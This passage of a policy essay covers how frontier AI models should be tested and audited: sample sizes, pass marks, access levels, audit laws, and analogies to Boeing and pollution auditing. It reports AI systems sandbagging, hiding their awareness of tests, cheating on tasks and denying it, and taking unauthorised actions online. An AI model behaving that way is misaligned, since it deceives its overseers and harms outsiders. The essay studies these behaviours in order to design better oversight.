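A public plan could reveal the test questions, a problem drug trials do not have. A developer could instead deposit the full plan with the regulator and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later altered the plan, its code would no longer match the published one.

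### The steps, and what the European Code asks for

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the most detailed official standards for testing frontier models. It generally calls for methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises its rules on access and resources, and *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises those on elicitation. METR's template framework shows how a developer might apply the rest.

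| Step in the protocol | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Name the route to harm | Scenarios for each main risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| Choose the measure | Results that are valid within the test, hold outside it, and can be reproduced |
| Set the elicitation effort | State-of-the-art methods that match the skill of likely attackers and the model's expected use |
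| Test with safeguards on and off | Access for evaluators to a version with minimal safeguards, where one exists and security allows |
| Fix the number of runs | No set number, but adequate staff, computing power and time, with at least 20 business days recommended |
| Set the pass mark | Risk tiers defined by the developer, with a safety margin |
| Retest after changes | Lighter tests at chosen points in development, and a full assessment before release and after material changes |
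| Report all results | A report to the AI Office on the risks and safeguards |

The Code is strongest on access and elicitation. It leaves the number of runs and the pass mark to the developer, and it does not require anyone to register a plan before testing. A developer could follow it conscientiously and still choose a sample too small to find much.

### From a route to harm to a measure

"Biological risk" is too vague to test. A tester needs to specify a route to harm, including a person, a goal and the obstacle that the model might remove. The person might be a biology graduate with no experience of dangerous pathogens who cannot work out why an experiment keeps failing. Some routes involve no malicious person. A company might give a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an ordinary job, and the agent might finish it by doing something its user would have forbidden.

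The first route requires measuring how much the model helps people, most directly through a randomized trial. Some participants have the model, others do not, and all attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for these trials and warns that decisions about thresholds cannot rest on studies that are underpowered, poorly designed or badly documented. The coding agent needs a simpler measure, the share of runs in which it does what it was forbidden to do.

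Testers often use a less expensive substitute, such as a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory methods, and assume that the scores track the harm. Doctors have learned to be careful with such substitutes. They used to give some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of the 55 that Kaplan and Irvin examined, found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate.

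The format of the questions matters too. Gringras put the same questions to models with and without a list of possible answers, and measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points on the benchmarks where the format mattered. The scoring method changed along with the format, so the shift reflects both, not a change in the models. Scoring alone could also alter the conclusions. If Gringras had detected refusals with a simple keyword rule instead of having another model judge the answers, four of five exploratory findings would have come out differently, some of them reversed. If a protocol doesn't specify the format and the scoring rule, testers can influence the result by choosing them.

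For deliberate misuse, the measure should also account for repeated attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of yielding to a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. The rate per attempt is useful for comparing models, but to judge the danger, a regulator needs the chance of success within the number of attempts a determined attacker would make.

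### Elicitation effort and safeguards

The protocol should set a budget for elicitation that specifies the hours of expert time, the number of attempts at each problem, the amount of computation, and the tools available to the model. The Future of Life Institute's examples of good practice under the Code also include fine-tuning, which is extra training on the task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A written budget does not solve these problems, but it lets a second team repeat the elicitation and check whether it gets the same result.

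More testing effort is worthwhile only if it separates dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur illustrates this with a testing campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Suppose a tester instead uses a fixed list of prompts, on which an unsafe model misbehaves one time in 1,000 and a safe one half as often. The tester would need about 4,400 prompts without any misbehavior to learn as much. But if a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the tester learns less from five failed campaigns than from one failure of the first kind of campaign. Developers and testers often report only the share of attacks that succeed, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

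Testers need to run dangerous-capability tests with safeguards off as well as on, and to report which condition applied. Testing with safeguards off shows what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting round its filters, or during a lapse like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Testers also need results with safeguards on to measure how much protection ordinary users and the public have. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured whether models could break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and warned that the results did not reflect performance in public deployment.

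### How many runs

Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of runs and another in 4%. The protocol must say how often the test may raise a false alarm and how often it may miss a real difference. By convention, a 5% significance level means that two equally safe models would appear to differ only 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that the test would detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. The number of runs needed for each model is approximately

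n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Here this gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0384) / 0.0009, or about 420 runs per model. In that many runs, the first model would misbehave about four times and the second about 17 times. With only 125 runs each, the test would have at best about a one in three chance of detecting the difference.

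Smaller differences and rarer failures take many more runs to detect. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs per model, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.4% takes about 4,300.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are correlated. If testers run each scenario m times and the correlation between repeats is r, they must multiply the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 420 runs become 1,260. Writing more scenarios is therefore usually better than repeating a few many times, although testers need some repetition to measure how consistent the model is.

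When testers have only one model and see no failures, how much they learn depends on the failure rate they are worried about. Kaur calculates that 458 prompts without a failure cut the odds that a model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of ten. But 520 such prompts cut the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only about 23%. A developer can do this calculation before spending anything on the test, and a standard should require it.

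### Pass marks, retests and full results

A developer could write its pass mark as "no significant evidence that the failure rate exceeds 1%". This would reward small tests, since a test with ten runs will rarely produce significant evidence. It is better to make the developer show that the rate is below 1%, by requiring the upper limit of a 95% confidence range to fall below that figure. The smallest test that can pass then has 299 runs and no failures. With one failure, the minimum is 473 runs.

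This rule also gives the developer a reason to run a larger test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. In a test with 2,000 runs, the same rule would allow up to 12 failures, and the model would pass about 79% of the time. The developer must choose the number of runs beforehand, because otherwise it could keep testing until the model passed.

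A passing result applies only to the system that the developer tested. METR's template calls for light tests whenever the effective computation behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools. For the most capable models on the market, it adds a full reassessment at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The way customers use a model can matter as much as its training. Gringras tested whether three kinds of scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work, changed measured safety by more than two percentage points, a margin set in advance. Two stayed within the margin on average. The third, which splits a task among separate copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. A developer that sells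 teams of agents would learn little about this effect by testing one agent at a time.

The developer should then report the result of every test it registered. A test with 80% power misses a real problem one time in five. If the developer runs it three times and reports only the cleanest result, the chance that the report misses the problem rises to 49%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for how developers describe their chemical and biological evaluations in model reports. These descriptions are valuable, but readers need a register to tell whether any tests were left out.

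### A common test across developers

When each developer designs its own tests, readers cannot compare the results. Gray Swan runs the same tests on models from many developers. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

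Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a customer cannot infer much about how a model will behave from who made it.

By the sample-size formula, about 120 independent runs per model would be enough to tell 0.8% from 8.0%. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, cheated in 1.1% of runs, and telling that from 0.8% would take about 16,000 runs per model. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore meaningful, but the order of the models at the top is close to meaningless. All the scenarios also reflect one company's idea of cheating, so a low score may not carry over to other kinds of cheating.

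### What an average hides

Gray Swan reports each model's cheating rate as an average over 25 scenarios. An average of 4% could come from a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario, or from one that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others. The second model is easier to deal with because its owner can avoid using it for that kind of task, but an owner who saw only the average would not know to do this.

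In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much unreliability such averages hide. They gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in families of four close variants. By the strictest measure, a model solved a family only if it would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but solved only 86% of families on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families.

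A model's accuracy on single answers is not enough to work out how many families it will solve. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time, but it solved 92% of families because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed and the rest from questions they failed only sometimes.

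These tasks measure competence, not danger. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. But the method would suit safety tests well. A protocol can require testers to run each scenario and its close variants several times and report the worst results alongside the average.

Averaging over models can be just as misleading, because it can hide changes in opposite directions. When Gringras used the scaffold that splits up tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on avoiding sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same questions.

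### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct than a bad average. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

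The 80% figure would mean less if the model also mistook a lot of real work for tests. Recognising a test also does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. But if it does, tests could greatly understate misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, and adding more runs would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

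The 2.3% figure shows that testers cannot rely on a model's output to reveal any suspicion that it is being tested. They can run the same scenario in two versions, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible, and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also compare test results with a sample of real use. If a model misbehaves more often with customers than it did in the laboratory, the test was unrepresentative, whether or not awareness was the cause. Matching rates give some reassurance about common failures, but not about those too rare to appear in either sample.

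### Weak elicitation, cheating and leaked questions

Testers can tell that elicitation was weak when a second team, or the same team with a larger budget, gets a much higher score from the same model. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 35% of families at low reasoning effort and 68% at high effort. A protocol can require testers to plot the score against the effort they put in. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

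A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared models that hid their abilities and another tried to detect which models were doing so. Training the models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability, while better prompts did not do so reliably. The same training sometimes improved honest models as well, so a jump in score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for a safety test, because an attacker who could train the model would get the higher score in either case.

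Scores can also be too high. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it does not have, and it also shows a tendency that the test was not meant to measure. Testers need to read a sample of the full records of what the model did, and the protocol should specify beforehand how they will score runs with cheating.

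If test questions leak into training data, the model may simply remember the answers. The usual sign is a much better score on old, published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and withheld the rest, and Gray Swan keeps its questions private. But when an outsider runs a test on the developer's servers, even private questions reach the developer. The protocol should therefore bar the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, and provide for replacing them regularly. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

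### Protecting people outside the test

An AI test can hurt people who have nothing to do with it. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that year that models under test had affected outside systems.

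In medicine, an ethics committee must approve a trial before anyone enrols, and in many large trials an independent board watches the results and can recommend stopping. The participants must also consent. The owner of a website that a model reaches during a test has not consented, so the duty to protect outsiders ought to be at least as strict. A protocol should list the systems that the model may touch and block all others by default. It should also name a person who watches the test and can stop it, and specify when that person will stop it and how quickly the testers will tell anyone affected.

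The safest method is to let the model act only in a simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which other language models simulated the entire environment, so no action had real-world effects. This let AISI switch off the model's cyber classifiers and see what it would attempt.

However, a model may recognise an unconvincing simulation, and the result is then weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use. A sealed copy of a real network is more convincing but costs more to build. Live internet access is the most realistic setting and the only one that exposes strangers to harm, so testers who want it should have to explain in the protocol why they could not answer their question with a sealed network.

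## Choosing who tests and what they may see

Even a good protocol leaves many decisions to the testers, such as how long to keep trying when a model refuses and whether to spend another week on an odd result. Their decisions will depend on who pays them, what they know, what the developer lets them see, and whether they can publish results it dislikes. A regime can use four kinds of tester.

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Power to publish |
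|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Knows the model best, but has blind spots | Complete | Chooses what to publish, beyond what the law requires |
| A contractor it pays | Weak, because the developer pays and decides whether to hire it again | Often high in one field, such as cybersecurity | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows |
| A licensed auditor | Potentially strong, if it can lose its licence and has many clients | Unproven, because the profession is only now forming | Could be a legal right | Could publish a summary and give a regulator the full report |
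| A government institute | Free of the developer's money, but exposed to political pressure | High in Britain, less well funded in the United States | By the developer's consent | Its own choice, unless its government objects |

Developers will always do most of the testing because they have the model first and understand it best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for also using outside testers. A team that works closely together tends to dismiss its own doubts, and a company racing to release a product puts pressure on its safety staff to sign off early. British and American government testers have already found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them.

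Outside evaluators include nonprofits such as METR and companies such as Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. An evaluator that takes no fee is more independent than a contractor, but it still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let a manufacturer's employees do part of the regulator's job, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly this can go wrong. One of the aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case a single sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

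The FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to make many of the findings needed for certification. Boeing employed the unit's roughly 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to this unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

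Boeing's early briefings described MCAS as a modest addition that would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, up from 0.6. Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing this change. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of it, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

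In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that several members of the authorised unit knew about this result but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the members who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a new critical feature. It must also approve each member of an authorised unit, and the Act penalises managers who interfere with their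 work. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not replace so many engineers.

Brundage and colleagues rightly conclude from the case that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest, but the details suggest more specific remedies. A developer should have to tell its outside testers whenever it changes a system they have examined, and company staff who know of a danger should be able to report it directly to the regulator. AI developers also face weaker oversight than Boeing did. Boeing's unit exercised powers that the FAA could take back, whereas a developer's test team in California answers to nobody outside the company.

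### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside tester still has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays the tester. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians also repeated a random sample of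 the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

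This evidence is unusually good because it shows an effect on the harm itself as well as on the paperwork. The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so it does not show which change mattered most. It may also transfer imperfectly to AI, because an auditor's opinion that a model is not hiding its abilities cannot be checked as simply as a chimney reading, which a technician can repeat with a second probe.

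Repeating tests would still catch an auditor who had skipped them or made up the results. If a regulator repeated one test in five, chosen at random, it would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rechecking at least one of ten falsified results. A levy on developers could pay for both the audits and the rechecks.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment should never depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still expect to lose future work if its report is harsh. They urge progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that keep auditors financially independent of the companies they audit. Accountants sometimes limit financial dependence by capping the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%. Few auditors could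 find so many, which makes a central fund more attractive for AI than for ordinary accounting.

### How much confidence an audit can justify

Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can establish | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
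| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; systems the company did not mention; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, safety documents, decision records and staff across the company | Careless practice; selective reporting of results; whether the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
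| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception by people who have compromised the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

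The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. It could honestly conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and could report that the company followed its release procedure. The two highest levels are meant to detect lying as well as mistakes, and AAL-4 would be strict enough to verify compliance with a treaty between rival countries.

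Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Most duties under the state laws fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost the smallest of them at most 0.2% of revenue. Cost is therefore a weak reason to stop at AAL-1, though the shortage of skilled auditors is a better one. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits and so have an interest in demand for them, but the paper frankly describes what each level would miss.

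Above AAL-1, auditors also examine the company as a whole, because they can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. They might examine the best-behaved product while the company runs a riskier version internally. The developer might relax a filter the week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately might be unsafe together, or the public product might be well defended while the servers that store the model's weights are not. Similarly, an international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification concluded that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents it submitted.

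### What an outside tester may see

The European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap by separating access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They combine these into three access levels, which are distinct from assurance levels, the measure of how far others can rely on a tester's conclusion.

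At AL1, the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers ("black-box" access), and it gets minimal information about how the model works. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities, especially if the developer turns off the filters and supplies a version that does not refuse requests. Reading the model's written reasoning can help the evaluator tell a refusal from an inability. But if the evaluator does not find a dangerous ability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

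AL2 gives the evaluator "grey-box" access to some of the model's internal workings, along with substantial information about the model. The evaluator might see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of answering a question with a dangerous "yes", a black-box tester would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that answer, while a grey-box tester could read the probability after asking once. Information about the safeguards also helps the evaluator decide where to look for weaknesses. This level may suit a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor.

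At AL3, the evaluator has "white-box" access to everything inside the model, can train it further, and receives comprehensive information about how the developer built it. This allows the most accurate assessment. For example, the evaluator can use the training method that exposed deliberately hidden abilities in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Charnock and colleagues reserve AL3 for cases such as a very large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

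Even with AL3 access, an auditor could not tell whether the company follows its own safety rules, because these levels are designed for testing a model's dangerous abilities. The auditor would need decision records and interviews to check that. Deep access also doesn't help much if testers have too little time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish evaluations of less than a week from those of more than 20 business days, and note that longer ones let testers design new methods, find faults in them and run them again.

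### What outsiders get in practice

Developers usually give outside evaluators far less access than the higher levels would require. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, while a few got early or privileged access. Developers negotiated the terms case by case in confidential contracts, and some did not name the evaluators they had used. Nobody repeated the assessments when developers updated their systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

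Some examinations have gone deeper. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR has since examined unredacted evidence on Anthropic's automated research, and AISI has tested OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. In each case the developer agreed to the examination and could have refused.

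The US government's testing also depends on agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the Commerce Department's AI testing body access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on risks and ways to reduce them, but gave the body no power to stop a release. In 2025 the government renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts that the government also refocused the center on national security.

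The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has become less open. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this will lead the center to soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The whole sum would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits.

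In August 2026 the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration did not release the text, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are demanding.

Britain's institute, AISI, is larger and more experienced but has no more legal power over developers. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, but it cannot compel a company to hand one over. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports the administration's explanation that it wanted to secure American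 systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

A delay of 17 days is serious when a tester may have less than a week with a model before its release. It also shows that a foreign institute needs consent from others besides the developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access and the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in British policy. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. The leading developers are mostly American, and a court in London could not easily force one to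 defy its own government, but a British law could make access for AISI a condition of selling the model in Britain.

### The new audit laws

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside checks. From 2028, SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits. The bill passed the legislature with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The audits check only compliance, so they resemble the part of an AAL-2 audit that compares practice with policy. They may miss models that a developer releases and replaces between audits.

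Even so, the Illinois audit addresses a real problem, because outsiders in California and New York have little means of telling whether a developer follows its own framework. Auditors can already check compliance, without waiting for a better science of evaluation. The law would be stronger if the auditor also had to say whether the framework's tests could have detected the dangers they were meant to.

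California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 provides for outside bodies, called "independent verification organizations", to examine AI models and systems. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's office describes the laws as creating a framework and a registry, which would not by itself require every frontier developer to undergo an audit.

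Illinois has therefore created demand for audits, and California has begun to organise the supply through a registry of auditors. A registry makes it possible to remove bad auditors if someone inspects their work, but it could do harm if customers treat registration as proof of skill. California could prevent this by requiring auditors to publish the assurance level of each audit and by registering them separately for each speciality. An expert in computer security may know nothing about pathogens.

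### Is there anyone to do the work?

One fair objection to compulsory audits is that the AI auditing profession barely exists. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing a frontier developer. Many of the people with the right skills also work for the developers or own shares in them. If the law creates demand for audits faster than experts can meet it, large accounting firms may take on the work and rely on checklists.

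No single firm needs every skill, because a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in biology, security or corporate governance. Some shared tools already exist, including Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which several other national institutes use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for assurance firms and that Britain's national accreditation service then certify the firms that meet them. They cite 12,500 jobs in the British assurance industry, but that number is a poor guide to how many people could audit a frontier developer.

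Legislators can also phase in audit requirements. Illinois left almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audit duties. Starting with AAL-1 audits and compliance checks would give auditors experience while researchers work on the harder methods. Waiting for a mature profession before requiring any audits would probably not work, because few people will train as auditors if nobody is required to hire them.

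### Would access leak secrets?

A frontier model's weights may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor or a hostile state, and every outsider with access adds a risk of leaks. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that even the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

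Companies considering a merger manage similar risks by letting a small team study confidential records in a "clean room" and keeping that team away from commercial decisions. An AI developer can let auditors work at its offices on its own computers, record what they do, limit each person to what the task requires and close their accounts on a fixed date. It can also let them run experiments on a model through an interface without giving them a copy of the weights. Auditors who break these rules can face contractual or professional penalties.

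Newer tools might protect both sides by hiding the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried one that runs evaluations inside a sealed section of a computer chip, but only on small systems not in commercial use. For now, audits have to rely mostly on the ordinary controls, which are good enough for documents, interviews and most testing. Handing over a complete copy of a model would be much harder to justify, and few audits would need it.

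Developers have good reason to insist on these controls, but the secrecy objection is mostly about how auditors get access. If a company still refuses access, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

### Will the companies capture the auditors?

Capture is the most persistent of these problems. An auditor may depend on the developer for fees, access and perhaps its staff's next jobs. The Gujarat experiment shows that paying auditors centrally and checking their work can make them much more honest. Brundage and colleagues would also bar auditors from owning shares in a client, require public registers of financial interests, and impose a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a developer. The waiting periods would have to be short or flexible at first, because few people have the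 skills. For example, a recent employee of a developer might work on one technical question but not lead the audit.

The recent history of the American center suggests that government testers can come under pressure too, which is a good reason to use testers with different sources of funding. A government institute could test for dangers that involve classified knowledge, while private auditors examine the company's practices and a public body inspects the auditors. A developer or a politician would then have to influence several institutions to suppress a finding.

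After the Enron scandal, the United States created such an inspector for accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on at least one point. The board selects riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, two decades of stricter independence rules have not been enough to make auditors reliable. An AI regime that licensed auditors without inspecting their work would have no comparable way to find out how often they failed.

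## Deciding on release, and who may stop it

In the United States, the developer decides whether to release a model after the tests and audits, under a safety framework that it wrote itself. The European Commission has more power than any American authority, but only after a model is on the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

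A company and the public may reach different decisions about release even if they agree on what the test results mean. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer $2 billion in sales and remove a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The delay is worth $10 billion to the world. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so the delay is worth at most $1 billion to its owners, who do better by releasing immediately.

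### A safety case for an imagined model

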